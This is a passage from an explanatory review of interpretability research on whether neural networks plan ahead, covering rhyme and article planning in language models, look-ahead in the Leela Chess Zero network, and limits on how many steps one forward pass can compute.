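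The "green" experiments may be better evidence about evaluation than the pair of candidates is. If the model checked a planned ending against the requirement to rhyme, "green" should have failed after "grab it". Instead, the model wrote a line that led to "green", and none of the eight steered lines in the table rhymes either. The simplest explanation is that rhyme helps determine which words become candidates and the model does not check them afterwards. But strong steering could have overridden a check that normally works. The model also failed to end on the injected word in 30% of cases, and it may have rejected the word in some of those. The printed examples are all successes, so they can't settle whether the model checks its planned endings.

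## How widely other language models plan ahead

The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance comes from one closed model. Four later studies looked for planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" and report it in models with only 1 billion parameters, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in a model with 14 billion.

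The two groups ran different tests, and most of their results are compatible. Open models commonly carry a rhyme from one line to the next, and they sometimes prepare the last few words to suit it. There is much less evidence that they build a whole line around a chosen word, as Haiku seems to.

### Planning one word ahead

The simplest case is the choice of an article before a noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded whether each model continued with "a" or "an". All the models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" rose with size and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

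The threshold depends on the task. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models from 8B upwards always chose "is" correctly, while the 4B model did slightly worse than chance. The smaller models could do the subtraction, since they wrote the right number whichever verb came before it, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, no model chose the less common article, "la", correctly more than 60% of the time.

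In the 14B model, the description activates features for "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". When the researchers set the "accountant" features and others like them to zero, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied these features by five in examples that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the "accountant"-type features had much effect on "a", which the models seem to write by default.

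The planning features seem to influence the choice of article mostly through intermediate features, as expected if the model works out the article from the noun. A feature for "accountant" could instead promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, and the boost had much less effect than it did without freezing. When the 4B and 8B models failed on "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded, so their main weakness may be that they don't reliably represent the noun early enough.

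Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. For pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", they computed a steering vector from questions about each noun and added it at a single token near the end of a new question. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made the model answer "heart" more often, and write "a" more often and "an" less often.

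This does not contradict the poor performance of the smallest Qwen-3 models, because steering can reveal a link from noun to article that is too weak for a model to produce "an" unaided. Maar and colleagues also used an easier task, with two worked examples and questions that small models could usually answer.

However, steering at the end of a question could change what the model takes the question to be about, which would also change the article. A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B gives somewhat better evidence that the answer itself affects the earlier word. The researchers asked how many keys were left after someone lost 4 of 7, and steered the model towards the answer "1". The model wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1", so the steering had changed the number as well as the verb. But this question was an outlier.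 Across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time.

### Carrying a rhyme to the next line

A couplet has several words between the cue and the target, so a model has more room to prepare. Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", with 20 test lines for each. For each test line, they had every model write the second line of the couplet 50 times, with and without steering towards another rhyme family. The method is cheap. The project's page on Manifund, a research funding site, lists the computing cost as 600 to 800 dollars, whereas training a cross-layer transcoder for even one modest model takes days on a high-end chip.

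Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. The exceptions were Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two base models (models without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests), which rarely rhymed even without steering. After the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the wording changed well before the last word.

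Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models rhyme without steering. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its attribution graphs usually showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending in poetry became active. They caused attention heads to read from the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound were active, and copy the sound forward.

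Interventions supported this account. When the researchers boosted the near-end features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too early, and some rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed the same features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

They then steered the models toward a different rhyme by suppressing the features for the sound at the end of the first line and boosting those for another sound. The 14B model ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good given that it normally rhymes about 60% of the time. In the 8B and 14B models, steering also changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did. But the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With steering still on, the models produced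 it about as often after the original wording. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, the models planned forward but showed little backward planning.

In the larger models, however, a few couplet graphs contained a feature for a particular word before the model wrote it, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". The researchers used features of this kind to steer the continuation of ordinary children's stories. Steering changed one continuation from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the steered continuations contained the word, made sense and had adapted the words before it. These features seem to help the model set up short phrases rather than whole lines.

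Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which Nainani and colleagues classified as improvisation. This is consistent with the Qwen-3 results, in which the rhyme sound was available early but the model usually selected a word late.

### Where the rhyme is held

Much of the disagreement is about which position researchers intervene on. The last word of the first line has its own sound, so changing its activations may just make the model treat the line as ending in a different word. A line break has no sound, so if a model relies on information about the rhyme at that position, earlier computation must have put it there.

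In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui compared these two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line. In the larger models, a probe on the line break did better than one on the first word of the second line. This advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1B Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the 27B one. In the Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models.

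The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. They took five pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "doom" and "dread". While the model continued the "doom" line, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the "dread" line, and counted how often the model's line rhymed with "dread". The table gives the percentages for nine of the models when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once.

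| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied substantially on the line break. In Llama 3 70B and Qwen-3 32B, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but changing those activations had almost no effect, so the information there went largely unused.

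Ma and Rui also replaced activations one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B. Replacing the last word's activations had an effect in the lower layers but largely stopped having one around layer 30. Replacing those at the line break began to have an effect at about the same depth, peaking at 63% at layer 33. They conclude that the model moves the rhyme from the word to the line break around these layers. The test used only five pairs of lines, so the size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

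The researchers traced the move to attention heads that read from the last word and write to the line break. Replacing any one head's output had no measurable effect, so a search that tested heads one at a time would have missed them. Replacing the top three together also had no measurable effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter version, they passed on only what these heads had read from the last word. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer.

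Maar and colleagues had found much the same pattern with steering. Steering at the last word affected all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so the two studies agree on the models they both tested.

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break while Llama 3 70B does not. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Gemma models treat a comma and a line break as two tokens where the others often merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models do this too and don't use the line break. Nobody has yet explained what sets these two models apart.

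In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. They steered the model at the line break and measured d, the difference in logits between the start of the steered wording and the start of the original wording. They then switched off the steering and gave only these two heads the outputs they had had under steering. The share of the effect that this recovered is

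(d_patched − d_unsteered) / (d_steered − d_unsteered)

For the "brick" couplet, d was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with the two heads patched, so patching recovered 89% of steering's effect. For three other couplets, it recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. These heads contributed little when the model answered questions, where a different head was important. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that Qwen-3 used different circuits for articles and for couplets, rather than a single planning mechanism.

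A model that uses the line break to plan may not need it. Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed and planned well with either one blocked, but rhymed poorly with both blocked. The second line pointed to its rhyme most strongly when both were available. The model can therefore use either position to find the rhyme, so Ma and Rui's description of a "handoff" from one to the other is slightly too simple.

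It is also unclear whether these models represent a specific word at the line break or only a sound. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, activations from the "dread" line led the model to write "creaking bed". This shows that the activations transferred the sound, but not that the model had already picked "bed". Their example prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", which makes it harder to tell whether the model would adapt the line to its ending.

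Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between the rhyming words "night" and "light". They report results for one first line, where steering at the line break changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The larger model may therefore represent something about the particular word, as Haiku does, but this is weak evidence.

Gemma 2 9B seems to prepare for a rhyme rather than just copy the last sound it has read. Its feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the next line should rhyme, but not at the line break after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break.

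### A new plan or a new prompt

Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal depends mainly on steering at the last word of the first line, which usually worked best in the lower layers. In those layers, the activation at "brick" probably represents little more than the word itself, so pushing it from "-ick" towards "-ain" may be close to replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt. Even a model that improvised its rhyme at the last moment would then end on "rain". Successful steering there shows that the model uses the sound of the first line, which any model that rhymes has to do.

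The regeneration test, in which the model supplies the last word of the second line without seeing the first line, is more informative. All 23 models produced the right rhyme more often than chance. They produced the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as often as they produced the original rhyme from ordinary lines, so the subject of the first line can't explain the result.

Even if steering at the last word only changes the prompt, the changed rhyme still affects the words the model writes before the rhyme. This looks like backward planning, and it seems to occur in very small models.

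The steering vectors may carry meaning as well as sound, and if they do, I would put less weight on the result. The vector for "-ight" comes from lines that end in words like "light", "night" and "bright", several of which concern light and darkness. Adding it could push the poem towards that subject, and "light" is a likely word after a phrase like "bathed in a golden" whether or not the line has to rhyme. Maar and colleagues balanced their lines across the words in each rhyme family, which reduces this problem but can't remove a meaning that many of the words share. Hanna and Ameisen steered with features for the sounds themselves, and found little sign that the new line suited the new rhyme.

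The two tests also set different standards. In the regeneration test, the model is given only the unfinished line, so even a slight lean towards the right rhyme can beat chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the steering already supplies the rhyme, and the rewritten line has to make it even easier to reach. A line whose wording favoured the rhyme only slightly could pass the first test and fail the second. This would explain how both groups could be right about Qwen-3 8B and 14B, which they both tested.

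Evidence about timing supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads usually matter towards the end of the second line. The Qwen-3 models retrieve the rhyme from earlier text when the line is nearly over, and the clearest examples of preparation are short phrases like "in the night". Most likely, these models have the rhyme available from the start but mostly don't use it until the last few words. If so, it is fair to call a small planning effect "universal" in the models that Maar and colleagues tested, and to call planning that shapes most of a line "rare".

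### Planning in code

Small models may plan better in some tasks than in poetry. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve and applied the same definition of planning that the model's couplet had not met. They classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 got neither label, so the study doesn't show how often the model plans in code.

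One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. After writing "sorted(marks", the model added a comma and an instruction to sort by item 1, which is the second item in Python. Features for "1" were active before it wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the exercise. As with "an accountant", a later token affected a small choice just before it.

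The method seems less reliable at showing when a plan forms. In the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the first layer at the word "find". But the prompts open with a stock instruction to write a function, and "find" comes right after it, before the model has read what it is supposed to find. Features at that point can't yet represent a plan for part of the formula, though they may have helped to produce the "2" later.

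### Size and training

Planning generally increased with model size in these studies, but so did skill at the tasks. Maar and colleagues found that all their measures of planning in couplets were correlated with how well a model rhymed. When a model seldom finds a rhyme, researchers have little chance to detect planning for one. Among couplets that the models rhymed reliably, the measures agreed less with one another, and starting to plan earlier did not necessarily improve the rhyme. Some models reached a suitable word before the line would naturally end.

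Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late as models get larger because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the target and also learn how to prepare for it, which differs from task to task. Learning to choose "an" before "accountant" does not help a model lead up to the word "night". A small model can probably reduce its training loss more by learning simpler things first. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that storing information for later tokens mattered more in larger models.

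The usual form of training may also weaken the incentive to plan. In pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct token before predicting the next. If it favours "a" where the text has "an accountant", it is penalised for that token but still makes its next prediction from "an". In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has written itself. If it writes "a", it has to continue from there, and a bad start can spoil the whole answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this should put more pressure on models to plan. This is plausible, but none of the four studies isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

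The studies found mixed differences between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhymed better and generally scored higher on planning. But the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also responded to steering at the line break, so instruction tuning did not create that mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is". They suspect the training data explains this, since instruction tuning concentrates on maths and the "is" task requires subtraction.

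Nainani and colleagues gave the 24 exercises they had classified to the base version of Gemma 2 2B. It solved all 11 on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. If its six failures had been distributed at random across the 24 exercises, all six would have been on planning exercises only about 1% of the time. However, the planning exercises may have been harder.

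The failures suggest that the base model could plan but sometimes planned toward the wrong token. On the tetrahedral numbers exercise, it had two competing targets, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to write the correct formula. On another exercise, forming the largest number from a list of digits, the tuned model prepared to sort the list, while the base model planned toward the token "max" and never sorted it. Nainani and colleagues reasonably conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it, although their evidence is a few examples from one small model.

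### Evidence from a more capable model

The open models in these studies are far less capable than the best current systems, so a lack of planning in them is weak evidence about what stronger models do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the carrot couplet. Their tool's description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, states that the model plans this ending ahead of time.

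The causal evidence is weaker. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, then rebuilt activations from both the original and edited versions. They added the difference between the two at the line break. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may have more influence at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

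The description is also uncertain evidence that the model had already chosen "rabbit". The copy of Opus 4.6 that writes the description might infer "rabbit" from an activation that contained only information about a carrot and the sound of "grab it".

The choice of prompt is also a problem. Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", the exact line Lindsey and colleagues published for Haiku in 2025. Opus 4.6 is a later model and may have seen that line in its training data, so it could have been recalling the ending instead of planning it.

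## How a chess network uses future moves to pick the present one

Chess avoids some of the difficulties of studying planning in text, where a couplet can end in many acceptable ways and a model may have memorised a published one. Researchers can choose chess positions where only one move wins and check that move with a strong engine. Whether the move wins may depend on another move two turns later. If a network finds the winning move in a single forward pass, researchers can test whether its activations represent the later move and whether its choice depends on that representation. Jenner and colleagues found that both were true of Leela Chess Zero's policy network in many difficult positions.

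### The network and its training

The network has about 109 million parameters, roughly as many as GPT-2 small. Each of the board's 64 squares is a token, and the input records which piece, if any, stands on it. The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, or 360 heads in all. Its MLPs are unusually narrow.

After the last layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every square, one for the square as a starting point and one for the square as a destination. The score of a move from square a to square b is the product of the two:

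score(a → b) = start_a · destination_b

The network discards illegal moves and turns the remaining moves' scores into probabilities. Anything it has computed about other squares can affect a move's score only by reaching that move's starting or landing square.

Attention carries this information between squares, and the network can adjust its attention to suit the whole position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design of this kind, which made the full engine more than 100 rating points stronger. In one of the paper's examples, one part of the attention calculation favours important pieces and another favours squares a rook's move away. Together they direct attention from a white rook to a black knight it could attack.

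In normal play, the engine's tree search tries out possible continuations and spends more visits on the promising ones. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the policy network learns to predict how the search divided its visits among the available moves. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting, in one pass, the result of a search that examined many positions. Representing future moves would help with that, but so would a large store of familiar patterns.

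Jenner and colleagues left out the search and fine-tuned the network to work without the earlier board positions it normally receives. This fine-tuning did not weaken its play. Even without search, a slightly smaller version of the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

### A sacrifice that pays off two moves later

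In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the black king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the knight's move is the first, the capture is the second and the rook's move is the third.

A simple rule about keeping pieces would rule out the knight move, which wins only because the rook can reach h4 afterwards. Since the network computes a move's score from the squares where it starts and lands, the researchers guessed that it might also store information about future moves at their squares. If so, the activation at h4 should affect whether the network chooses the knight move, even though no piece is about to go there.

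### How the researchers chose the puzzles

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They kept 22,500 of them, or 2.5%, using a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters as a filter:

- The weak network had to give every move the player needed a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
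- The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear continuation to look for.

The filter removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve, which makes sense in a search for look-ahead but means the results can't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. In an online summary, Jenner and colleagues report that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Many strong moves in a normal game may not need them.

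The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece the player just moved, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6, compared with 47% in the original collection. Most of the effects were weaker in puzzles without such a capture, so the averages overstate them for other kinds of tactics.

The researchers say that they did not tune the filter's thresholds to their results. According to the online summary, though, they started with unfiltered puzzles, found noisy and often small effects, and got clearer results after adding the filter. This is a reason to treat the effects as findings about hard tactical puzzles and not about chess in general. It doesn't make them spurious, because the filter selects for difficulty and not for any particular activation.

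### The square where the rook will land

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. To find changes that ruined the winning move for a subtle reason, they chose ones that cut Leela's probability for the move to below 10% but barely affected the weak network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original puzzle, one square and layer at a time.

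They measured the damage in log odds. For a move with probability p, these are

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Replacing the activation at the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so the reduction takes it to −1.88, and its new probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

The same intervention therefore cuts a move's probability from 50% to about 13%. A move that started at 90% would fall to about 58% and remain the network's choice.

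Two other squares were bound to matter. The altered square dominates in the early layers because it is the only difference between the two inputs, and the first move's landing square dominates in the late layers because it feeds directly into the score. For comparison, the researchers used the square with the largest effect among the other 61 in each puzzle. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to cut a probability of 50% to about 37%. Choosing the strongest square in each puzzle makes this a demanding comparison, but the third move's square still had more than three times the effect.

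In the knight puzzle, the most important square is first the altered one, h6, then the rook's future square, h4, and finally the knight's landing square, g6. The averages over all the puzzles show the same sequence.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's first move worse.

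The effects also varied between puzzles. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the podcast host Filan that they tended to be large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none. The researchers looked at some of those puzzles and thought they could explain why, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

### From the rook's square to the knight's

Information at h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches one of the squares from which the network reads that move's score. The researchers patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

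This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network. The researchers set only one to zero, the weight that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

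This is a striking result for such a small change, but the connection is only one of several routes by which future moves influence the present one. Cutting it had a smaller effect in most puzzles. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the pattern reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing this one. L12H12 seems to specialise in sacrifices like the one on g6.

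A larger group of heads appears to compute what a piece could do after a future move. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would land there, such as the rook heads for a rook. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

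This is some of the best evidence for look-ahead, because the damage depends on both the future square and the type of piece that will move there. A general disruption of the network would not be so selective.

Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time" because the rook's move comes later in the game than the knight's. However, both squares are tokens in the same forward pass, and the head uses only what earlier layers have computed.

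Leela's use of future moves differs from backward planning in text, in which a future word shapes the words the model writes before it. The two are similar in that the knight sacrifice on g6 prepares the rook's mate on h4, much as "like a starving" prepares "rabbit". But a language model can store its target and write several words towards it, while Leela starts afresh at each turn and has to find the rook move again. The experiments show that a representation of the rook's move affects the knight's move, but not that it later causes the network to play the rook's move, except by changing the position on the board.

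### Reading the third move from the activations

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. They gave it the first move's landing square, t₁, and had it score every square y as a candidate for the third move's, t₃:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here h_y is the activation at square y, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the probe learns U, V and c. The formula compares two squares the way an attention head does, because L12H12 had suggested that this would work. A second probe of the same form predicts where the third move starts.

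After layer 12, the probe found the right landing square in 92% of the puzzles it had not been trained on. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the network had learned in training.

Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed the network's play, but that many other changes did too. The researchers had no way to make the network prefer a different move by adding a direction, as steering does with rhymes. The probe's evidence is clearly about a future move, but it is correlational. The interventions provide causal evidence, though it takes some interpretation to connect that evidence to future moves. The two are more convincing together because they identify the same squares.

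Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three analyses on 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appears in the middle layers but is overridden before the output. They found similar patterns with somewhat smaller causal effects. In 61.6% of these puzzles, cutting the single connection in L12H12 had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. This is a useful check by a different team, though they studied the same network and built on the original code. It also shows that the evidence does not depend on choosing only puzzles the network solves.

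### How far ahead the effects reach

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move the effect was small, and a probe could read that move only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. The network therefore seems able to look no further than about the seventh move, which is the player's fourth.

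The size of the effect depended heavily on which squares the moves shared. Cruz labelled each line by its landing squares, so the knight sacrifice is "112" because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. The table shows what mattered for any three consecutive moves that begin and end with the player's own.

| Landing squares | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last square |
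|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The same order held for the third and fifth moves, and roughly for the seventh. In some puzzles, L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. It mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate.

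Cruz takes this as evidence that the network has a general mechanism it applies at several distances, rather than a separate one for each future move. The repeated order supports that view. But a mechanism that depends so much on captures and checkmates is less general than a procedure that plays out any sequence of moves. Some five-move patterns also did not fit the rule. When the opponent did not capture on the first move's square, patching single heads usually had little effect, so it is unclear how the network handles those puzzles.

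Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information indirectly, or this may be another case where a probe finds information that the output does not depend on.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

Cruz concedes that these experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing "sophisticated pattern matching". A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' online summary had already used the knight puzzle to make this objection. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to be good when the king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the open file. It could then learn the exceptions, such as when a black knight guards h4 or a bishop can drop back to block the check.

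The output of a network with a pattern like this would depend on whether h4 was available, so patching h4 would disrupt it. A head might carry that information to g6, and a probe might read the rook's destination. The network could therefore produce all three results by recognising a familiar combination, without any general procedure for working out what follows from a move.

The commenter argued that a procedure for calculating ahead should work on combinations that never appeared in training, while a store of patterns should fail on them. Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between these extremes. A network might learn a combination only for one set of squares, also for its mirror image, for any rook mate along an open file, or for checkmates in general. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads, which do similar work in many different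 positions.

That reply seems right about the mechanism. The network uses the rook and knight heads in more than one combination, at whatever square the piece is due to reach. But if we accept the reply, we can no longer claim that the network has a fully general algorithm, and we still don't know how much of its skill comes from these shared parts.

The same critic later tested Leela on 1,895 chess compositions with a single winning move. Composers design these puzzles to have unnatural solutions, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should do badly on them. Leela chose the right first move slightly more than half the time. But its value head, which predicts the outcome, gave White only about a 40% chance of winning when the move was right and about 30% when it was wrong. A player who had found the forced mate would have been almost certain of winning. The network also solved long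 mates more often than short ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a system that calculates move by move.

Jenner suggested that many of these puzzles were too hard for the network, which may have picked the right move because it looked natural. The filter with the weak network was meant to exclude such cases. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic accepted that the results would fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

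The test is good evidence that the network does not usually calculate a composition to its end. It is weaker evidence about look-ahead over a few moves, since a mate in four takes seven moves when both sides' moves are counted, as Jenner and colleagues do. But the predicted chance of winning was no higher for the shortest mates, which a reliable three-move look-ahead should have found. So the mechanism probably often fails in unusual positions or has little influence on the prediction. It did influence the prediction in Jenner and colleagues' own puzzles, where patching the third move's square lowered both the predicted chance of winning and the probability of the right move.

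Unfamiliar positions test generalisation more directly, though the best such tests used a different network. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy the moves of the engine Stockfish. They removed from its training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than a side starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles containing such positions and 58.8% of ordinary ones.

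The network did much worse on boards crowded with up to 15 white knights. About 90% of its moves on these boards were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's top move and 14% were among Stockfish's top ten. The network was also weaker than programs with explicit search at a chess variant that shuffles the starting pieces.

These results suggest that a chess network can learn more than memorised positions without learning anything close to a general search. They don't settle whether the network looks ahead, because an extra queen may leave a familiar combination intact and the researchers did not examine the network's internal computation. A better test would remove one type of combination from Leela's training data and check whether the same attention heads still carried information from the squares of future moves.

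### One line of play or many

A heuristic picks a move from features of the current position. Look-ahead, as Jenner and colleagues define it, also uses a representation of a particular future move. Search compares several possible lines of play. A network could look ahead without searching if it followed one promising line and, when that line failed, chose a move that generally looks safe.

The experiments were designed to detect look-ahead along one line, since every puzzle had a single best continuation. The network might find that line by starting from the possibility of mate on h4 and finding a move that prepares it, or by starting from the knight move and working out what could follow. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not distinguish between these two procedures.

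Jenner suspects that the network does sometimes compare lines. In a few positions with two winning first moves, the team found that interfering with one move left the predicted chance of winning high, while interfering with both lowered it sharply. They did not test this systematically, though Cruz later studied puzzles with two competing lines. Jenner also expects that any search inside Leela would be specific to chess and full of heuristics, and that it could work without representing the goal of winning anywhere in the network.

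## How repeated internal computation lets a network revise a plan

A network that makes one pass per decision, such as Leela, has little opportunity to change a plan. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so if a plan forms in the middle layers and its flaw shows up in the late ones, few layers remain to replace it. Some networks avoid this by running the same layers again on their own results. The best understood of these plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and researchers have traced how its plans form, fail and are replaced. It is much less clear whether anything similar happens in language models.

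### How many steps fit in one pass

Some steps in a computation depend on the results of others. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas first. Lindsey and colleagues checked this order by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and those that promote "Austin", but hardly changed the "capital" features, which promote naming a capital in general. The model then gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely intact. The researchers also found a shortcut to the answer operating alongside the two steps, so the model does not depend on them entirely.

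The example shows how a chain of steps uses up layers. Asking for the mayor of that capital would add a third step, which could start only after the second had finished. The example doesn't show revision, because the model never represents the wrong state and then corrects it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this limit into a number. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path from one piece of readable text to the next. Operations that don't depend on each other can run side by side. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because the circuit can add both pairs at once and then add the results. For a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the depth is at most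 of the order

L (log T + log D)

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the list of numbers at each position. More layers add a lot of depth and a longer text adds very little. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, doubling the length of the text adds 8 operations to an upper bound of about 4,500. The bound for the 27B model is 11,662. These figures count arithmetic, and getting from Dallas to Texas probably takes a great many operations, so they can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps.

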